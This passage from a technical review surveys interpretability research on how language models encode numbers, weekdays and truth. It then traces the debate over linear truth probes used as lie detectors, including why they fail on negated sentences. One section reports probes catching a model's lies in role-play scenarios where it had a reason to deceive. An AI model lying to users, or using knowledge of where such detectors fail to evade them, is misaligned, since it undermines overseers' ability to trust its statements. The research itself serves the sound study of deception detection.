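They also show that the periods come from the numeral base. Probes for a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 worked well, but those for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. When they trained models on addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. So a researcher choosing a target needs to know which numeral system the network was trained on.

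### Adding by turning a dial

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that language models use the circles to add. It modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a combination of nine terms: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the activations would trace a helix as $a$ increases, because the point would circle while moving along a line.

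One can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles. To add 27 and 15 on the circle with period 10, one starts with 27 at 252 degrees (the same place as 7) and 15 at 180 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees, and their sum, 151.2 degrees, is the position of 42.

To test the fit, the researchers replaced the activation for one number in a sum with a reconstruction and measured how much this raised the score of the corresponding answer. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the real activation raised the score by 8.34, the reconstruction from all nine terms by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so they contain most of what GPT-J uses for addition.

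This isn't true of every task. When the task was to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, the nine-term reconstruction and the polynomial tied at 4.55, and both did worse than a reconstruction that made no assumption about shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. They suspect the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, which would require the MLPs to multiply.

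### How both results can be right

GPT-J's activations contain both a line and circles. A regression can recover a number's size from the line, while the circles supply its digits. Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts the claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the two findings mostly concern different parts of the same activation.

The two teams also judged their interventions by different standards. Zhu and colleagues counted an edit as a success if the model's answer became larger, which happened in up to 73% of cases. Levy and Geva required one particular number. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues also found signs that the model represents digits separately. They asked Mistral for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the 6 with the one from 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978.

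The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because they showed that the logarithm of a number is encoded linearly, not the number itself. Over numbers from 2 to 10 digits, a network can't encode both linearly along the same direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the two scales by measuring distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences in the logarithm explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues, whose probes predicted the logarithm, although Cacioli describes it as resolving a conflict with them.

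The 26 numbers are also a poor test of whether digits are represented, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0. A circle representing the last digit would hardly have shown up.

Switching the target between value, logarithm and rank would not have recovered the exact number, because all three arrange 1,000 numbers along one line. If that line runs from −1 to 1 with even spacing, the probe has to be accurate to 0.001 to identify the number, whereas it can be off by about 0.3 when reading a digit on a circle of radius 1. Levy and Geva suggest that models might store digits because of this robustness to noise.

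### Days and months

Some facts are inherently cyclical. The circles of weekdays and months mentioned earlier come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months.

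They then trained a circular probe with seven positions for days or twelve for months. To test it, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about that day. When they tried points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

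GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle too, but it got only 8 of 49 questions right, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect to clock times.

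They then moved the activation halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The time of day is therefore in the activation, but not in the angle. A probe that treated the angle as a continuous clock would also have had the wrong target, even though a circle works well for the seven days.

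### Birth years and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied numerical facts that the prompt does not contain. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as when Karl Popper was born, and tried to predict the model's answer from its activation at the name. The target was the model's own answer rather than the true one, so gaps in its knowledge didn't count against the probe.

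They used partial least squares, a linear regression that first finds the few directions most related to the target. Seven directions explained 91% of the variance in birth years. The figure was at least 79% for death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, but only 43% for elevations.

Taking logarithms would not change the conclusion for birth years, because the logarithm of the year is almost perfectly linear between 1800 and 2000. Populations range from thousands to billions, so the choice of scale can matter a great deal for them.

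Rank correlation doesn't capture this difference. Heinzerling and Inui pushed the activation along the directions they had found and measured the rank correlation between the size of the push and the model's answer. Along one direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved from 1902 up to 2012 and down to 1880. Its answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, moved from 40,000 down to 12,000 and up to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The rank correlation was 0.98 in both cases, although one answer changed fairly gradually and the other jumped by a factor of more than 30,000.

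Longitude would suit a circular target, because places at 179° east and 179° west are close together but 358 degrees apart as plain numbers. Heinzerling and Inui used the plain numbers and still got a good fit, noting that the order breaks only at the 180° meridian. A circular target matters more for digits because the last digit goes from 9 back to 0 every ten numbers.

### Is a circular target linear?

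By the definition used so far, the cosine and the sine are both linearly encoded if a weighted sum of the activation predicts each one accurately. The wave probe is also linear, since each of its 1,000 scores is a weighted sum of the vector, and Kadlčík and colleagues call it a linear classifier. Calculating the angle afterwards is a nonlinear step, but it has no trained weights and uses only the two predictions. That makes this relabelling easier to defend than Othello's, where the experimenter has to supply whose turn it is.

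The digit is not represented linearly if "linear" means that a single direction carries it. Moving an activation along any one direction can't take it through the digits 0 to 9 in order, because the path through them curves. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a flat plane within the activation space, but also nonlinear because each needs two dimensions instead of one. The circles contradict the strong linear representation hypothesis only if that hypothesis requires every feature to be one-dimensional.

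## Why did truth probes fail on negated sentences?

A language model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the information that the statement is false. Several groups have tried to build lie detectors for such cases by training probes for truth. The early probes separated true statements from false ones fairly well, but did worse than chance on many statements containing "not". Critics inferred that the probes were probably not measuring truth. Later work suggests that such probes do detect truth, but mixed with a second variable that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

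### Early evidence that models encode truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They ran the statements through OPT 6.7B, a language model from Meta, and trained probes to predict from its activations whether each statement was true. To check whether the probes worked on a new subject, they trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, and accuracy was still fairly high. The probes had three hidden layers, so they were nonlinear.

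Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had taken a different approach that needs no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and runs both versions through the model. Exactly one of the two answers is true, and few other features of a text follow such a rule. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities $q^+$ and $q^-$ of being true, training minimises

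$$(1 - q^+ - q^-)^2 + \min(q^+, q^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Even with a linear probe, accuracy was often over 80%, though only 62.1% on GPT-J.

### The test with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. For the labelled method, they kept Azaria and Mitchell's probe design, added 10,000 statements about capital cities, and reported the best of ten probes for each test. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly.

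| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | None | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | Negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | None | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | Negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

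Without negations in the training data, five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%. Adding negations about the other subject raised all six, but only to between 53% and 63%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably finding some feature other than truth that matched it in the training data. One candidate they listed, "true and contains no negation", doesn't fit their own numbers very well. A probe that detected this feature would label every negated statement false and get about half of them right. A probe that scores 37% is wrong more often than right, so the feature it reads must tend to reverse when "not" is added.

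The poor scores after retraining are weaker evidence than they look. When the test was on negated facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements, about 3%, were negated. A probe could ignore negation and still do well on nearly all of its training examples. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, which may have hurt the probes, although Levinstein and Herrmann considered it an advantage. A probe that had learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true might well give the same label to "The earth does not orbit the sun."

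CCS did no better in their tests, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. Its accuracy can't fall below 50%, because it trains without labels and one chooses afterwards which end of the probe's scale means "true". The training loss was still low. At layer 56, the average output was 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not". Each pair contains exactly one negated statement, so detecting "not" satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly.

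Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so they subtracted the average activation of each group, affirmative and negated, and divided by the standard deviation. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't help, possibly because the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer. A linear probe can't tell two groups apart by their averages once those are equal, but a nonlinear probe can still use differences in how each group is spread out.

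### Adding the opposite statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements were simpler than Azaria and Mitchell's and followed fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]". These two templates also had versions negated with "not".

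Probes trained on the city statements and their negations transferred better to other kinds of statement than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words, a subject not in their training data. With the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and the matching "smaller" statements classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

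Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for negated city statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later layers.

One proposed explanation involves two features. The first is truth, and the second might be "close association", meaning that the two things named in the sentence belong together, as Beijing and China do. Closely associated names usually make an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. If association is the stronger feature, true statements therefore separate from false ones in opposite directions for affirmative and negated sentences. If truth is stronger, they separate in the same direction for both. When a probe is trained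 on both kinds of sentence, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on truth.

The probability the model gives a text behaves similarly. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country, although this would make the statement false. The correlation between truth and the log probability of the text was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish words, it was 0.95 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely continuations of ordinary, nonfactual text. These probes could classify the affirmative Spanish statements but scored below chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. So the truth probes must have been detecting something besides probability.

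### A model with two truth directions

It was still unclear whether truth had one general direction or separate directions for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) studied this in *Truth is Universal*, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They took about 3,200 affirmative statements on six topics, negated each one with "not", and recorded the activation at the final full stop after layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

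They describe each statement by two labels. Truth, $\tau$, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Polarity, $p$, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then approximate the activation as

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of one topic and polarity, so it includes whatever those statements have in common, such as the presence of "not". The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements, where $p = 1$, and from true to false in negated ones, where $p = -1$.

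To find the two vectors, Bürger and colleagues subtract $\mu$ from each activation and choose the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the total squared error of the approximation. With equal numbers of statements in every group, the solution is simple. Let $d_A$ be half the difference between the average true and the average false activation for affirmative statements, and let $d_N$ be the same for negated ones. Then

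$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{2}$$

Any two vectors have a half-sum and a half-difference, so one can always write the averages for a single topic in this form. The fit is informative only if the same two vectors also work for topics that weren't used to find them.

Bürger and colleagues tested this by fitting the vectors on five topics and classifying statements from the sixth. They centered the activations by subtracting each test group's average, then classified each statement by the sign of the dot product of its centered activation with $t_G$ or $t_P$. The general direction was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was also accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero. It still captured information about negated statements, because reversing its answers on them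 would have made almost all of them right.

The two directions also account for much of the variation related to truth. For each topic, the researchers averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately, then found the perpendicular directions along which these averages varied most. The first two explained more than 60% of the variance and were close to $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third direction of similar importance.

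These two directions don't capture all the information about truth, though. After the researchers removed both from the activations of the city statements, a new linear probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic, and they trained on equal numbers of statements from every topic to keep such features out of $t_G$.

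### Why the old probe gets negations backwards

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$, because $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are equal whenever $p = 1$. If its weights follow the difference between the average true and false activations, they point along

$$t_A = t_G + t_P$$

After subtracting $\mu$, the activation of a negated statement is $\tau(t_G - t_P)$, apart from noise. The probe's score for it is

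$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot\tau(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

The probe therefore gets negated statements right if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$ and wrong if it is shorter. This holds at any angle between the two vectors. If they are perpendicular, the score for an affirmative statement is $\tau(|t_G|^2 + |t_P|^2)$.

Suppose $t_G$ has length 1 and $t_P$ has length 1.2. True affirmative statements then score 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, and true negated statements score 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. The table shows all four cases, using a city from the dataset.

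| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $p$ | $\tau p$ | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.44 | True |
| Bhopal is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2.44 | False |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.44 | True |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.44 | False |

As the fourth column shows, the second variable, $\tau p$, is the truth of the sentence without any "not", because removing "not" reverses a sentence's truth. It is +1 for both sentences about India and −1 for both about Peru. The old probe measured a mixture of $\tau p$ and the truth of the sentence as written. In the example, $\tau p$ is the stronger of the two, so the probe's answers match the truth of the sentence without its "not".

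The scores for negated statements are less than a fifth as large as those for affirmative ones, so noise will often change their sign, and a probe can do worse than chance without being wrong every time. With these lengths, a probe that gets 82% of affirmative statements right would get about 43% of negated ones right if the noise is bell-shaped and equally strong for both. The 37% that Levinstein and Herrmann found would require $t_P$ to be about 1.45 times as long as $t_G$. These estimates are rough because their probes were nonlinear and they did not centre the negated statements separately.

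The lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ differ between models and layers. In Llama 3 8B, true and false negated statements hardly separated along $t_A$, so the two vectors must be about equally long there. The formula also fits the changes Marks and Tegmark saw from layer to layer. The dot product $d_A \cdot d_N$ equals $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, and it is negative when affirmative and negated statements separate in opposite directions, zero when the directions are perpendicular, and positive when they line up. The same training data could therefore give a probe that labels negated statements backwards in an early layer and one that labels them correctly in a later layer.

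Balanced training data solves the problem because the $\tau p\,t_P$ term cancels when averaged over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The difference between the average true and false activations then points along $t_G$ alone.

CCS also excludes $\tau p$, but for a different reason. A statement and its negation have opposite values of $\tau$ but the same value of $\tau p$, so a probe that reads $\tau p$ gives both the same answer, which the loss penalises. Polarity is also opposite within each pair, so CCS can detect "not" instead of truth.

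The model may represent the truth of the sentence without its "not" along $t_P$, but association between the two names or the probability of the text would give almost the same values on these datasets. Number comparisons in Llama 3 8B separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, so $t_P$ doesn't matter for every kind of statement. Yet in LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in opposite directions. The relevant feature there may be which of the two numbers is bigger, which also agrees with truth in one kind of statement and disagrees in the other.

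### From a direction to a classifier

The held-out tests of $t_G$ relied on subtracting the average of each test group. That requires a whole batch of statements with the same topic and polarity, roughly half of them true. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), that works on single statements. It learns $t_G$ as before and trains a separate linear probe for polarity. For a new statement, it measures the activation along both directions and combines the two numbers in a final linear classifier. The polarity reading allows for a slightly different threshold for negated statements. (The classifier also multiplies the reading along $t_G$ by the square root of the number of tokens, because the truth signal gets weaker in longer statements.)

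The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of an ordinary linear probe and CCS. All three were trained on affirmative and negated statements.

| Method | New topics | "And" and "or" statements | The model's own lies and honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 75.1 | 95 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 94.5 | 70.2 | 79 |
| CCS | 82.3 | 69.7 | 73 |

The ordinary linear probe did as well as TTPD on new topics, so balanced training data was enough to fix the problem with negation without the new classifier. CCS also did far better than in Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, so its earlier failure wasn't general.

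TTPD did help with the last test, in which the model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. Half of the 52 scenarios gave the model a reason to lie. Bürger sorted 208 replies by hand and counted only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. The ordinary probe detected only 57% of the lies, while TTPD detected 90%. In the final version of the paper, Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy both for factual statements and for these scenarios.

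The classifiers might have detected the reason to lie instead of the lie. To check, the researchers looked at honest replies in scenarios where the model had a reason to lie. TTPD classified 90% of these replies correctly on average, but there were only six.

### Does the model use the general direction?

Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing an activation along a truth direction changes the model's answers. To find which activations affect the answer, they first took a prompt asking whether a statement was true and swapped single activations between a version with "Chicago is in Canada" and one with "Toronto is in Canada". The activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the very end of the prompt had a strong effect.

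They then gave the model two Spanish translations already marked as true or false, followed by a third for it to judge. At the end of the third statement, they added the probe's direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scored each edit by the share of the normal gap between the model's answers for true and false statements that it closed. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident that false statements were true as it normally is for true statements, or the reverse.

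The table gives the scores for directions that run from the average activation on false statements to the average activation on true ones. The first column lists the training data. The last row uses likely and unlikely text instead of true and false statements.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
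| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The method for calculating the direction matters a great deal. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a linear probe trained on cities in the usual way scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although both types of probe classified the statements about equally well. Ordinary training tilts a probe's weights away from other features that overlap with truth. This helps the probe separate the training examples, but the model may not store truth along the tilted direction.

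These edits show that the model uses something along the directions, but they only weakly test which variable it uses. All the edited statements were affirmative, so $t_G$ and $t_P$ should both push the answer the same way. Even the direction for likely text had a large effect, although probes trained on such text are poor at detecting truth. The best evidence for the general direction is in the second row. The direction in that row was trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so $t_P$ should cancel out, and it worked better than the direction trained on cities alone in all four columns.

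The number comparisons don't fit this pattern. In the smaller model, adding the "smaller" statements made the edits much less effective, even though it made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. A more decisive experiment would apply the edits to negated statements, where adding $t_G$ should make the model more likely to answer "true" and adding $t_P$ should make it less likely.

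### How this differs from Othello

In Othello, researchers got linear probes to work by changing the target variable from colour to ownership. Truth probes didn't need a new target, because the label "true" was linearly readable from the start. The probes that failed needed training examples that varied a second variable, polarity, by including both affirmative and negated sentences.

Language models also store the product of truth and polarity, $\tau p$, whereas Othello-GPT does not seem to store colour, which is the product of ownership and turn parity. Marks had already found in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that linear probes could read the XOR of a statement's truth and the presence of "not".

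In Othello, holding the second variable constant by training only on black's turns revealed a linear encoding that a probe for all turns had missed. Holding it constant in the truth experiments, by training only on affirmative statements, instead produced a probe that looked successful but had learned the wrong direction.

The objection that relabelling supplies what the probe should find is also weaker here. Bürger and colleagues do multiply truth by polarity in their fit, but with balanced data that product affects only $t_P$. The general direction $t_G$ is then half the difference between the average true and the average false activation, which requires only the plain truth labels. A reading along $t_P$ gives $\tau p$, so one would have to multiply by $p$ again to recover $\tau$ and classify the statement. Bürger and colleagues expect that using both directions would improve accuracy only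 if polarity could be detected reliably, and TTPD leaves $t_P$ out.

### What is left of the negative conclusion

Levinstein and Herrmann were right that the probes they tested could not serve as lie detectors and had learned something that matches truth only in a limited setting. But the probes may not have missed truth entirely. If the two-direction model applies to LLaMA 30B, they were detecting a combination of truth and $\tau p$. A broader claim that language models have no linear encoding of truth common to affirmative and negated statements is false for the simple statements and the models tested since.

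The reversal is smaller than the one in Othello, because Levinstein and Herrmann never drew that broader inference. They expected more negated examples would probably produce better probes, and they considered it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs. No one has shown exactly why their retrained probes did so badly. One possible reason is the small share of negations in the training data. Another is that they probed only three late layers, whereas both Marks and Tegmark and Bürger et al. used layers nearer the middle.

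Their conceptual objections don't depend on negation, and most of them still stand. A probe learns to predict human-written labels, so it could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. Balancing the data with negations can't separate the two, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate them either. Statements that most people are wrong about could separate them, but people may mislabel those statements too.

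Methods without labels have a similar problem. CCS looks for a variable that obeys the rules of logic, but truth isn't the only variable that does. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also adds up to 1.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe's output need not be what the model believes. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that a representation carry information about the property, that the model use it, and that it be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's edits give some evidence that the models use the representation. They give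 little evidence about whether it can be wrong, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that the models were very likely to get right.

Finally, the general direction $t_G$ could itself combine several features. A commenter raised this possibility when Bürger presented *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and gave the XOR of "true" and "in French" as an example of such a feature. A probe trained on English would then fail on French for the same reason the earlier probes failed on "not". Bürger agreed that this can't be ruled out, since nobody can test every possible change in the data, but pointed out that $t_G$ had worked on new topics, new types of statement, role-playing scenarios and sentences with different final punctuation.

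## How far do truth directions generalize now?

Bürger and colleagues called truth universal because a single direction, the general truth direction $t_G$, separated true from false statements, with or without "not", on new topics. Most of their evidence came from one layer of one model and from short factual sentences. Researchers have since tried other layers, models, tasks and settings, and most of their results narrow the claim.

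These studies usually report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement wins three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe separates them perfectly but in the wrong order. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have an AUROC of 0.98 on negated statements and an accuracy near 50% if the word "not" shifts all its scores to one side of the threshold.

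### The verdict on negations changes with depth

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

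The two truth directions explain this. A probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive one. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and $t_G$ about 10%. If these shares reflect squared lengths, $t_P$ is nearly twice as long as $t_G$. Setting the length of $t_G$ to 1, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 3.8 = 4.8 and a true negated one scores 1 − 3.8 = −2.8. The probe still separates true and false negated statements by a wide margin, but it scores the false ones higher. At layer 12 the two directions explained about 33% each, so the two terms roughly cancel. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

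The early probes must capture more than polarity, which Poulis and colleagues say is mainly what they capture. All the negated test statements have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only "not" would score about 0.5 on them. To score near 0, a probe has to track whether the sentence would be true without its "not". The early layers may encode that Paris and France belong together, and later layers may combine this with the negation. If so, the model itself does the multiplication by polarity that a linear probe can't.

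Bürger and colleagues also studied layer 12, so their two equally strong directions seem to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of it. For simple facts, the case for a general direction is therefore stronger in later layers, where a probe trained without negated statements classifies them correctly.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that weak language models, rather than the probes, caused the failure on negations. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference.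 Bao and colleagues concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

The trend is informative, but the conclusion doesn't follow. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they tested only one layer per model. More importantly, a score below 0.5 shows that $t_P$ outweighs $t_G$ at that layer, not that $t_G$ is missing. To look for $t_G$, they would have had to train on negated statements too.

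In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) did this with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated. A direction fitted to the affirmative versions had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, computed from both polarities, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. So even a model this small can have a general direction that the test by Bao and colleagues would have missed.

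In this model, the true-minus-false directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. This explains another of Vicidomini's results. He took the differences between true and false versions of many statements, mixed the two polarities, and computed the dominant direction without using the polarity labels. It was close to $t_P$ (cosine similarity 0.959) and far from $t_G$ (0.157). In the two-direction model, the differences are $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones, so the longer vector dominates. Using the dominant direction as the truth direction in this model would therefore have meant choosing one that reverses on negations.

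### Harder statements and other prompts

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. Probes trained on single city facts transferred well to pairs of facts joined by "and", and to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can check by confirming both facts. With five cities the model has to count, and the probes transferred poorly. A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city statements had 0.82. In further tests, the difficulty began with lists of three cities.

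The results for arithmetic were similar. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements. But it did much worse on two-operation sums, and probes trained on those scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

These failures count against a universal direction only if the model can distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's own answers. If Llama can't work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, its activations won't contain the answer for a probe to find. The counting result is harder to explain this way, because the 0.82 shows that the activations contained some information about truth, which the probe trained on two cities mostly missed.

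The prompt also affects the probe directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Most of this effect vanished when they kept the question but dropped "Answer:". Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence while keeping "Answer:" also changed the directions, though by less. The probes read the final token, so part of the change probably comes from reading a position where the model is about to reply. Under most of these instructions, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to city facts than they did without the instructions.

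Truth probes can also be somewhat useful beyond simple statements. Bao and colleagues applied one to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, so it rejected about a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

### Are "true" and "false" opposite directions?

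A single truth direction implies that moving away from "true" means moving towards "false". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) questioned this by adding statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model has no knowledge with which to judge such a statement true or false. In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others.

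The effective rank of the two probe directions measures how many dimensions they fill, from 1 if they lie on one line to 2 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 1.73 for an ordinary linear probe and 1.93 for the researchers' own method, which uses every token of a statement instead of only the last. The researchers conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

The third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). True and false are exact opposites, but the direction to "true" from the average of the other two classes is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction to "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8 instead of −1. The finding is therefore compatible with one axis from false to true, plus another feature that marks unfamiliar names. It does show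 that the axis alone can't describe a model's knowledge, because probes with only two classes labelled many invented statements true or false with high confidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They moved the activation just before the last words of a statement and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The standardised difference was 0.439 for their own "true" direction, 0.411 for TTPD, the classifier from Bürger and colleagues that models polarity, and 0.155 for the plain difference between the average true and false activations. This favours modelling polarity, but the size of the gap is puzzling because the data contained about as many negated statements as affirmative ones, so the plain difference should already point roughly along $t_G$.

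### One general direction or several?

Some of the transfer does not come from the wording of the statements. Garg trained a classifier on only the text of number comparisons and got 49% accuracy on Spanish translations, where the published activation probes had reached 97%.

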